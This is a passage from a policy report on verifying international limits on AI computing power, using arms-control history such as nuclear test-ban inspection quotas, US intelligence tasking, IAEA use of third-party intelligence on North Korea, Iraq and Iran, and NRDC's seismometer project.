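If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the verifier needs more than 90%. Deterrence depends on the chance that the cheater perceives, so a verifier might deter more by keeping some of its methods secret. A government that believed superintelligence would give it lasting dominance could see the gain as almost unlimited, and no realistic inspection programme would deter it without a very severe penalty. For smaller gains, a verifier can raise the chance of detection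 with a fairly modest increase in inspections. In the middle row of the table, going from 95% to 99% requires 45% more inspections.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over such a number in the early 1960s, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious events on Soviet territory each year. The United States asked for 20 annual inspections in 1960, 12 to 20 in 1961, eight to ten by late 1962, and seven in February 1963. The Soviet Union never offered more than three.

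Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 events a year remained unexplained, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to inspect at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, seven would have a 31% chance, and 20 would have a 68% chance. In practice, inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. None of the proposed numbers of inspections would have made cheating impossible, but even three might have worried a cautious government.

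Better seismology gave American officials some reason to ask for fewer inspections, because it showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had thought. But it didn't determine their figure of seven inspections. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators already thought his terms too soft. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw inspections as a cover for spying and had trouble defending even three at home.

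The two sides never agreed on a number. Their treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside, and left underground testing legal. Governments could handle AI similarly by banning only undeclared sites large enough for their agencies to find, such as those above 100,000 H100e, and accepting that they might miss smaller ones. They would have to revise the limit far more often, because better algorithms would make the same 100,000 H100e more capable every year.

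## Why intelligence agencies resist outside direction

A limit set at the level intelligence agencies can detect works only if the agencies are looking. A researcher who doubts that they are looking hard enough cannot order a search. In the United States, a short chain of officials decides what intelligence agencies collect, and the agencies have many reasons to keep everyone else out of that decision. They are right to protect their findings and write their own conclusions, but they have much weaker grounds for ignoring outsiders' questions and evidence.

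### How a priority becomes a satellite's task

American intelligence collection starts from a ranked list called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an internal note from the year the system began, describes a matrix that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. The entries are secret, but one might pair advanced computing with China. Agencies use the ranking to allocate collection and money. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool in American intelligence.

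The *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out who decides what. The Director oversees all the intelligence agencies. The table adds the role of Congress.

| Decision | Who has authority | Who advises |
|---|---|---|
| Top priorities | President and national security adviser | Cabinet secretaries and agency heads |
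| Other priorities | Director of National Intelligence | The same people, and government topic experts |
| Tasking of satellites and other national systems | Director of National Intelligence, unless the president or defence secretary takes over | National Intelligence Collection Board |
| Money and required reports | Congress | Its intelligence committees |

Before collection begins, officials turn each priority on the list into requirements, which are specific things they need to know, and label them with the framework's codes. Collectors then receive tasking, such as an order to photograph one site on certain days. If two requirements compete for the same satellite, the director decides between them. The defence secretary can take over tasking under plans agreed with the director.

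The list changes slowly by the standards of AI. President Biden told senior White House officials in a memorandum to update the president's priorities at least every two years, ExecutiveGov reports. At the current growth rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power would rise about sixfold in that time. But the director can change an entry at any time to deal with an emerging issue.

In Britain, ministers hold most of this authority. The prime minister chairs the National Security Council, which sets the priorities. The foreign secretary answers for MI6 and GCHQ, and the home secretary answers for MI5. A parliamentary committee examines the agencies' work, but Parliament passes no annual intelligence act in which members could demand a report on foreign compute. A British think tank therefore has fewer ways to influence the agencies than an American one.

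The American directive gives outsiders no formal role either. Even the topic experts who settle competing proposals must be senior government officials. The directive requires officials to prepare a version of the matrix for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so allied governments see more of it than American researchers do.

A think tank therefore needs a sponsor. Suppose it wants to know whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia contains smuggled Nvidia chips. It could take its evidence to the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary could propose the subject as a priority. That may be unnecessary, because Chinese technology is almost certainly a priority already. A sympathetic official could instead write a requirement under an existing code, which is much easier than changing the framework.

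In December 2025, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) created a mission manager for all intelligence collection on China, another official worth approaching. The director had until mid-June 2026 to fill the post, which expires at the end of 2030.

### Protecting secrets and hiding gaps

Agencies rarely explain in public why they turn outsiders away, so observers have to infer the reasons from laws, directives and past cases. The strongest reason is protecting sources and methods. The law makes this one of the director's duties, and a mistake can get a source killed. In 1962 Soviet authorities arrested Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, who had helped to correct estimates of the missile gap, and they executed him the next year.

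An agency risks exposing its sources mainly when it answers outsiders' questions. A report that a building holds 40,000 chips could lead investigators to the few people who had counted them. Agencies withhold such details from international inspectors for the same reason. But an official can read a think tank's question, or its list of suspicious buildings, without revealing anything.

Agencies can also share some secrets with a few outsiders. The Senate Intelligence Committee favours faster security clearances, or one-time briefings on secret material, for leading AI companies and researchers. The aim is to help counter foreign threats that involve American AI, so the idea would have to be extended to cover foreign data centres. Congress has gone further on biological threats. Its 2026 act ordered a plan to declassify more intelligence about them, or lower its classification, and share it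 with allies and companies.

Agencies also worry that a request will reveal what they don't know. Suppose a state could put a covert project in any of four provinces, and an American agency has good sources in three. If the state chose at random, it would have a 75% chance of picking a province the agency was watching. But if the agency asked a think tank to study the fourth province and the request leaked, the state would know to build there.

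This is a sound reason not to give outsiders a list of unanswered questions. It applies much less when an outsider raises a question first, provided the agency responds to all such questions in the same way. If officials replied "we have that covered" whenever it was true, their silence in other cases would reveal the gaps. A think tank should therefore expect no reply, and can't assume from silence that nobody read its work.

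### Too few satellites, linguists and chip specialists

Intelligence agencies have limited time and resources. Chris Rasmussen, who manages a publishing project at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, says in an NGA article that the agency "lacks the time and resources to cover every topic". A linguist who is reading Chinese procurement notices can't translate intercepts about Taiwan at the same time. Outsiders don't see what an agency would have to drop to meet their request, and they don't bear the loss.

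The strength of an agency's objection depends on the request. Searching all of China means covering about 9.6 million square kilometres. Checking a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, at five square kilometres each, means covering 5,000, so the full search is nearly 2,000 times larger. An agency could reasonably refuse the full search but agree to check the list. Outside groups can also read some of the source material, as C4ADS did with Chinese procurement documents.

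An agency with too few people who understand AI hardware has more trouble telling a good request from a bad one. According to IFP, the government's leading semiconductor expertise is in the Commerce Department office that runs chip subsidies. Even specialists make mistakes, as Epoch AI's did with the cooling at Microsoft's Wisconsin site. An intelligence officer without their background could dismiss a sound estimate or believe a poor one. The agencies don't publish how many chip specialists they employ, but a shortage would be a reason to seek outside help.

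Congress has tried to fix a similar shortage in biotechnology. The 2026 act requires six agencies to name a senior official for the subject and orders a formal intelligence estimate of Chinese progress within a year. Its AI provisions deal with other matters, such as the agencies' own use of AI, protecting American models from theft, and removing DeepSeek's app from secure systems.

### Team B and the fear of politics

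Outside groups usually have their own goals. MIRI wants a halt to frontier AI development, Nvidia wants to sell chips, and IFP wants tighter export controls. Each would find some estimates of Chinese compute more useful than others. Agencies fear that such groups will try to influence the answer as well as the question, and a famous experiment in 1976 supports that fear.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, thought that official estimates were too relaxed about Soviet strategy. In 1975 it asked for a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. Three outside panels examined secret evidence on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on aims, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired. The organisers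 had deliberately picked members who were pessimistic about Soviet intentions.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority, and it overstated several weapons programmes. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also looked for evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without sound. It found none but suggested that Moscow might have deployed one anyway, even though the lack of evidence should have made such a system seem less likely.

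The Team B exercise had more influence than its accuracy deserved. The official estimate that year was more pessimistic about Soviet aims, the dispute leaked to the press, and opponents of arms control used Team B's arguments for years. But the CIA's analysts were not much more accurate on some points. An internal review in 1989 found that official forecasts since 1974 had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces.

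Team B is good evidence against letting a group with one point of view write a rival conclusion. It is weaker evidence against outsiders in general, since the Air Force, an insider, produced the worst estimates of the missile gap. A fairer test on AI would ask people with opposing views the same narrow question, such as how many Ascend 910C chips Huawei made in a year, and later compare their answers with better data.

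Congress is also worried about political pressure within the agencies. The 2026 act requires five of them to survey their analysts about bias and politicisation at least once a year for two years. A pending Senate bill would forbid analysts to shape a report for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Neither measure stops an analyst from using an advocate's data after checking it.

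### Foreign money and careers

The same Senate bill reflects strong suspicion of outsiders. It would bar the director from using one account to support analytic work with any American charity or think tank that receives, has received or expects money or help from a foreign government outside the Five Eyes alliance. A single old grant from Japan or Norway would disqualify a group, even if the grant was for unrelated work. The public part of that account was about $679 million in 2026. The ban would not affect other agencies' budgets.

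Caution is reasonable because a hostile government could use a friendly institute to plant false evidence or learn what interests American analysts. A separate clause in the bill covers research and advocacy groups with support from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Venezuela or Cuba. The wider ban is too blunt because it would exclude many of the international groups best placed to work with several governments on verification, while a group with secret foreign funding could lie about it. Agencies could require groups to disclose their funding, and could check the groups' data against other sources.

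Of the reasons for this resistance, career incentives look most like institutional habit, though there is little public evidence about them. An analyst who adopts an outsider's estimate that turns out to be wrong has to explain why they trusted it, but may never have to explain ignoring a correct one. Secret reports can also seem more valuable than public ones simply because fewer people have read them.

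The Senate bill could change those incentives. It would require analysts to use all available relevant information, and agencies to judge employees partly by how well they follow such standards. If reviewers counted neglecting public evidence as a failure, analysts would also take a risk by ignoring a good satellite study.

### The case for the agencies

Agencies can reply that they do accept outside direction. The president sets their top priorities, Congress controls their money, and the director reports to the president every year on how well they have responded. On this view, they resist direction only from people whom nobody elected or appointed. If a think tank could have a satellite photograph Inner Mongolia, Nvidia or a wealthy campaigner could ask for the same.

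The U-2 spy plane supports this argument. In 1954 Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, and James Killian, the president of MIT, urged President Eisenhower to have the CIA build a high-altitude plane to photograph the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had been unenthusiastic. Eisenhower approved the project in November, and the plane first flew the following August. Land and Killian were outsiders, but they were working on a study the president had commissioned, and he gave the order himself.

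Intelligence agencies don't always comply fully with elected leaders. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that agencies have historically failed to tell it promptly when they declassify information about sources and methods. Agencies also have some freedom in how they carry out orders, since a president can make a subject a high priority but doesn't choose which analysts work on it.

The argument is right about tasking, where someone accountable has to decide what to give up. But it doesn't justify an agency neglecting good public evidence, which anyone can offer without legal authority.

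### Tearline

The NGA already has a formal way to use outsiders' work. Its Tearline project publishes unclassified studies by universities and non-profit groups, based on commercial satellite images and open research. According to NGA's *About Tearline*, the agency gives data access and feedback on methods to contributors, who keep their copyright and editorial independence. Analysts can then cite the published work internally.

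The NGA pays for contributors to receive 15 years of archived images from six commercial companies, according to an agency leaflet. This would help anyone counting data centres, because using several companies' images could shorten the gaps between images that leave opening dates uncertain. Three of the companies operate radar satellites, which can see through cloud.

The arrangement avoids several of the agencies' usual objections. Authors can propose their own subjects, so the NGA doesn't have to reveal what it doesn't know. They see no secrets, and their conclusions do not become the government's. Existing studies use methods similar to those for finding data centres. Pfrommer and Burke's *Geolocating Explosive Growth in Preschools in Western China Due to 'Re-education' Policies* combined images with press reports and professional journals to identify 20 facilities that appeared to house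 Uighur children.

Tearline is small, though. The yearbook that the NGA (2025) released in June contained 14 articles, on subjects such as Chinese investment in Namibia and railways in Kazakhstan. A study also takes time to write and review, while a data centre can fill with chips in weeks. Contributors can't require the agency to follow up with its own satellites.

Such projects can also end suddenly. The NGA says Tearline builds on the precedent of the CIA's World Factbook, a public reference work on every country. The Californian broadcaster KION reports that the CIA has since closed the Factbook without warning or explanation.

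### What Congress can require

Congress can legally require intelligence agencies to answer an outsider's question. The 2026 act required the director to write a strategy for coordinating intelligence on emerging technologies and sharing it with other departments, including those that run export controls, but it did not specifically require a count of foreign AI compute. Congress can also end reporting duties it no longer wants. The same act repealed a requirement to report on trends in strategically important technologies and another for briefings on advanced AI chips.

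Besides Senators Husted and Warner's bill on Chinese AI, legislators made other proposals in 2026 that were closer to the subject. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed an assessment of Chinese AI chips, the factories that make them and the software that runs on them. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for the defence bill, includes one to add China's progress towards artificial general intelligence to an annual report on the country's military.

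The Senate Intelligence Committee wants a report before major AI exports and before the United States joins any AI agreement with a foreign government. The report would cover the other country's export controls, its dealings with China and the risk that it might pass technology on. It wouldn't cover the country's undeclared compute, which would matter more if the agreement limited AI development, though the committee could add this in one sentence.

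Legislators have better models for such a mandate in other fields. The committee asks for an assessment of how well the agencies collect intelligence on Chinese activity between the Earth and the Moon, a plan to improve that collection, and the cost in each of the next five years. The same format would suit foreign compute because it covers the collection effort as well as the findings. A law on Iran requires the director to tell Congress if Iran enriches uranium beyond 60%, and the 2026 act added a decision to build a nuclear weapon as a trigger. Congress could set a similar trigger for an undeclared cluster above 100,000 H100e.

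Lawmakers often drop proposals before a bill becomes law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence bill on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

### Choosing a route

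| Route | Who has to agree | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Priorities, tasking and organisation | A later president can cancel it |
| Legislation | Congress and usually the president | Money, posts and reports | It is slow, and the answers may be secret |
| Contract | One agency | The expertise available to analysts | The agency chooses the question |
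| Staff exchange | An agency and a host | Skills and personal contacts | There are few places |
| Public work | Nobody | The evidence analysts can use | No agency has to use it |

A presidential memorandum is the most powerful way to direct intelligence agencies, which is why IFP wants one for its proposed organisation on Chinese technology. In the 2026 act, Congress repealed the director's power to create new national intelligence centres and ordered the existing centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity to close. A joint organisation would now probably need a presidential order or a new law. Few think tanks can get a president's attention, and those that do may lose it after an election.

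Legislation lasts longer and suits a question that needs an answer every year. Contracts are better for filling gaps in expertise, but a contractor works on the agency's questions and may have to stop publishing on the subject. The House's intelligence bill would reveal more about how agencies pay for open-source intelligence, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Outside groups would then have a better idea of who might hire them.

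Staff exchanges add to an agency's knowledge without giving outsiders any control over the agency. The Senate bill would let five agencies each send two employees a year to organisations with experience in cutting-edge technology. That is only ten people a year, but an employee who had spent a year estimating data centre capacity could judge outside work for the rest of their career. The bill would also create an intelligence office in the Commerce Department, whose duties would include helping the department's experts, even those without security clearances, share their knowledge with the agencies.

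Public work is the only route that any group can take immediately. It can greatly affect debate even when the agencies already know the facts. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, and the Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field. US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The researchers gave officials evidence they could discuss openly, but there is no sign that the findings changed what the agencies collected.

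To influence what agencies collect, a study of hidden compute would have to give analysts something they could use immediately, such as coordinates, dates, a range for the number of chips and a clear account of the method. The researchers could send it to the Commerce Department and the intelligence committees at the same time, in case either was willing to sponsor a request. They would probably never learn whether an agency had followed up with a satellite. Tearline's contributors learn a little more, because the NGA sends them unclassified feedback on how the agencies used their work.

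## How governments have shared intelligence with international inspectors

Intelligence agencies have sometimes given satellite pictures and stolen documents to international inspectors. The IAEA has accepted such material since the early 1990s. This intelligence has helped inspectors challenge false declarations, but it has also given accused governments a reason to call the inspectors spies, a charge that was partly true in Iraq.

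### From a tip to an inspection

The IAEA has no spies or spy satellites of its own. It relies mainly on its inspectors' measurements and on states' reports about their nuclear material, which contain about 700,000 accounting entries a year. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes "third party information" as a very small part of the total. This is usually information that one government gives the IAEA about another, such as a suspicious attempt to buy equipment or an intelligence finding. Governments don't have to provide any, and Baker calls the practice informal and inconsistent.

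When a tip arrives, IAEA specialists judge whether it is credible and makes technical sense. A team assigned to the accused state compares the tip with the state's declarations, trade data, commercial satellite images and the results of earlier sampling. If the tip still looks plausible, the IAEA asks the state to explain, and may then ask to visit the site. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the director general can report to the board of governors, which has 35 member states. The board can refer the state to the UN Security Council.

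Some of the intelligence governments share with inspectors is wrong. In early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared the format and signatures with those of genuine correspondence, and in March the director general told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

### The Additional Protocol

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material and plants that states declared, so it missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, says in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that member states had designed a system that couldn't find undeclared plants, and that they agreed to strengthen it only after the Iraqi programme was discovered. In 1995 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

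States can add the Additional Protocol of 1997 to their basic safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including research that uses no nuclear material, and let inspectors into more places. Baker says inspectors can visit nearly any location in the country. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for particles of uranium or plutonium.

The protocol also made it easier to follow up a tip without causing a diplomatic crisis. The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but officials were reluctant to do so because it came close to an open accusation. Under the protocol, such visits are fairly routine. The protocol's main weakness is that states can decline to adopt it or can stop applying it, as Iran did in early 2021.

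### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the plant's waste. The two should have matched, but Blix told the Security Council that they did not (IAEA 1993). The analysis suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. Officials interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a history by the American government laboratory PNNL, said that North Korea had allowed the sampling voluntarily, apparently without realising how much inspectors could learn from it.

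The missing waste was easier to look for than missing plutonium because, by Blix's figures, extracting a kilogram of plutonium, which is smaller than a fist, produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States supplied satellite pictures of places where the waste might be, although Blix named the supplier only as "a third party". In September 1992 IAEA officials visited two suspected sites and dismissed one as not nuclear. The other seemed to be a one-storey building containing military equipment, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed another suspected waste site being covered with earth, shrubs and trees. Its layout resembled that of a waste site the IAEA knew near Baghdad.

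North Korea resisted informal requests for a visit, so on 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the building and the buried site. About two weeks later, the board saw the pictures in a closed session and supported him without a vote. One official recalls in PNNL's history that the board had until then opposed using information that not every state could provide.

North Korea objected to the IAEA's use of third-party information. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA replied that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore evidence of where the missing waste might be. This was a strong answer because the mismatch between the samples and the declaration would have needed explaining even if the pictures had been fake.

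On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence. The board declared North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. Inspectors knew from the satellite pictures where to look, but they could not get in. Ten years later Blix still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

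### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and disposed of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995. Blix later pointed out that UNSCOM had hardly ever found a hidden weapon, since Iraq had declared most of what was destroyed. It is therefore hard to say how much intelligence contributed to UNSCOM's success.

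UNSCOM depended on governments for aerial photographs, technicians and listening equipment. One operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about, used commercial scanners to intercept radio messages from the Iraqi units that were moving evidence around and also guarded Saddam Hussein. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, which reportedly helped the US choose bombing targets in December 1998.

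In a separate operation, the United States reportedly used UNSCOM's equipment for spying unrelated to disarmament. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending video from cameras at distant Iraqi sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. Officials told him they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the information worth the risk. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but not the Swedish and Australian diplomats who led the organisation. The Swede, Rolf Ekeus, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart. The American government would neither confirm nor deny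 it.

Iraq had already stopped cooperating and the inspectors had left before the December bombing, so the revelations did not end the inspections. But they showed that Iraq's complaints about spying had a factual basis, and they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, in December 1999.

Amorim's panel had recommended most of the changes. The new body would employ its own staff where possible instead of borrowing them from governments, buy equipment independently, and protect the sources of those who gave it information. Its relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", meaning it would receive information from them but give them only what was needed to clarify a tip. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought a strict one-way rule would be a mistake. Inspectors who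 found a foreign-made machine had often asked the supplier's government about it, and governments had used inspectors' findings to prosecute illegal exporters.

Blix led UNMOVIC when inspections resumed in late 2002. He says its inspectors visited many sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a collection of documents. The empty sites were useful evidence that the agencies were wrong about Iraq, and governments preparing for war should have given that evidence more weight.

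### The Iran documents

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that they said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile. Iran called them forgeries but later admitted testing some of the detonators they mentioned, saying the tests were for non-nuclear purposes.

Iran had one fair complaint, that it was being asked to disprove documents it could not examine properly. The IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form, and for years the suppliers would not let it give Iran copies. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), says that governments supplying intelligence often insist on anonymity too. He thinks a tip can justify asking questions, but the IAEA needs other evidence before it goes further.

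The IAEA spent years collecting such evidence. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten governments had contributed information, and that this information and its own findings were together "overall, credible". Russia objected. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), its diplomats had for several years been calling the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven". In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work continued afterwards. It had found no credible sign of any work after 2009. It took ten years to get from the documents to this fairly detailed history.

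A second set of documents led to firmer evidence. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear papers, and the IAEA then asked to visit places the archive pointed to. Iran replied that papers based on "fabricated information" gave the IAEA no right to ask. Inspectors eventually found particles of undeclared uranium at three sites, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank critical of Iran. The particles were evidence even if some of the archive was not genuine.

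This did not settle the political argument. The IAEA's director general raised the particles again on 9 June 2025. Three days later the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to bring about the attack.

### How true tips can mislead

Inspectors who refuse secret intelligence may miss hidden sites, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991. But if they depend on it, the governments supplying it can steer their inspections, even if all the information is true. In a hypothetical case, two countries each have four hidden AI data centres, and inspectors find half of the sites they get tips about but only one in 20 of the others. If all the tips concern the first country, inspectors can expect to find an average of two sites there and 0.2 in the second, which would make the first look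 ten times worse although both had cheated equally.

Getting intelligence from several governments helps inspectors only if those governments' interests differ. Allies may all pass on versions of the same report and ignore the same friendly country. Visits that inspectors plan themselves, including some at random, protect better against this because those governments don't choose where they happen.

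Independent corroboration is the best protection against forgeries, but it would be harder for compute than for nuclear material. Uranium particles can stay on a surface long after the equipment has gone, but chips leave no residue. Nvidia's common Blackwell racks hold 72 chips, so a cluster of 10,000 H100e would fill about 56 racks, and one of 100,000 would fill about 556. An owner might move the smaller cluster out within days of a request for access. The empty halls would still have large power connections and cooling pipes, but these prove only that the building could have held such a cluster. If inspectors arrived in time, they could compare serial numbers with a factory register, if one existed. Commercial satellite images might also show whether lorries had come and gone.

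### Each side's own satellites

American and Soviet arms negotiators avoided the problem of sharing intelligence with an international inspectorate by not creating one. Under the missile agreements of 1972, each side watched the other with its own satellites and drew its own conclusions. The START treaty of 1991 added detailed declarations and on-site inspections, with American and Soviet inspectors carrying out the inspections. Neither government had to convince a neutral body that its evidence was genuine, or reveal a source to act on that evidence.

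In return, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. According to Baker, such rules forbid acts such as jamming satellites and putting nets over mobile missiles. START also required both sides to leave data from missile test flights open to interception, with 11 exceptions a year. Some treaties made them open the roofs of missile shelters so that satellites could see inside. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of a later treaty, New START, recalled that non-interference was one of the easiest points to agree on.

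Governments could make a similar promise about AI, agreeing not to jam satellites, hide large data centres underground or disguise their cooling. Builders could leave new foundations uncovered for an agreed time so that satellites could photograph the layout. Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans, would need an exemption or an inspection. The promise would not cover human spies or hacking, which governments would still try to stop.

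Such rules would suit an agreement on the number or size of data centres, but not one on how developers use them. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can learn the broad outline of each other's compute and power infrastructure from outside, but cannot reliably learn what computations a rival is running. Checking the computations would require cooperation inside the data centre.

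### What could work between the United States and China

Getting intelligence from more governments would do little to reassure China. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands know a great deal about the chips and chipmaking machines that China buys, but all of them have close security ties with the United States. China would have its own intelligence on American sites, so it could at least give inspectors tips too.

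A protected channel would also have limited value. The IAEA keeps sensitive information on a separate network, restricts it to staff who need it, and binds them to secrecy even after they leave. These protections may be enough for a government passing on a tip about Iran, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give its best secrets to an organisation that employs the other's citizens, and either would object if its own citizens were excluded.

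Disclosure could work if it were limited to the allegation. The accused government needs to know the address, the dates and roughly how many chips the site is supposed to contain, but it doesn't need to see the photograph or learn who reported the site. Sharing these details is safest when a satellite found the site, because the address then doesn't point to a particular informant.

The most practical arrangement might be for each government to keep its intelligence secret and use it to choose which sites to inspect. START and similar treaties gave each party a quota of inspections. An agreement on AI could allow each government to name, say, ten undeclared sites a year for an international team to inspect at short notice, without giving a reason. The team would never have to judge whether a secret document was genuine, and the quota would limit harassment. To protect its sources, a government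 could use some of its inspections on sites it didn't suspect, so companies would have to accept occasional inspections even when they had done nothing wrong.

UNSCOM's experience would matter most once inspectors were inside a data centre. In the United States or China, they would be close to trade secrets and perhaps military work, so both governments would fear hidden antennas or their digital equivalent in the inspectors' equipment. Under START, the host country escorted inspectors, checked their equipment and supplied some of it. For AI inspections, both sides would need to examine the design of every device, then randomly choose which units to install and which to take apart.

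No one could force either country to open a building, since each has a veto in the Security Council. Blix said that inspectors seldom catch anyone in the act, because a state with something to hide would rather deny them access, but that the refusal itself is a warning to other governments. An agreement could specify what happens after a refusal, for example that the other country may suspend its own limits until inspectors get in.

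## What non-governmental groups could do in a verification body

Anyone can collect evidence about a suspected data centre from outside, though only a government can open it to inspectors. Private groups have measured nuclear tests, helped expose a secret enrichment plant and reported every year on a treaty that has no inspectorate. The groups that now count AI chips could do similar work for a verification body. Their main difficulties would be getting evidence about China and staying credible with both the US and Chinese governments.

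### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had observed a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests for ten years, although the US Senate had never approved the treaty that set it. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests and wanted a complete ban. President Reagan opposed a ban, partly because he doubted that anyone could verify it.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the two groups put seismometers near both countries' main nuclear test sites. The Soviet government approved the idea within a week. NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to Cochran (1987), *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*. American university scientists opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and by the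 end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. NRDC was not neutral. Its officials readily admitted that they wanted to push the Reagan administration into new talks on a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times article *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*.

The stations were useful because American agencies had been misreading Soviet tests. Seismologists work out the size of an explosion from its magnitude:

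magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

The Americans had derived A and B from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. Waves from Kazakhstan arrive stronger, so the formula overestimates Soviet tests unless it is properly corrected for the difference. The error can be large, as in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska whose true yield was 80. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that a correction was needed but chose about half the value the data supported. From 1981 to 1990 American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

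NRDC's early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Paine worked for NRDC, and van der Vink for the university consortium that later continued the project, so neither is a disinterested source. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

Both governments restricted the project. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test to seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the aim was to detect secret tests and NRDC was now getting advance notice of the official ones. But the stations would have missed any secret test during a shutdown.

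The Reagan administration limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and barred them from the proposed American sites unless they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada. They refused, and chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples in California.

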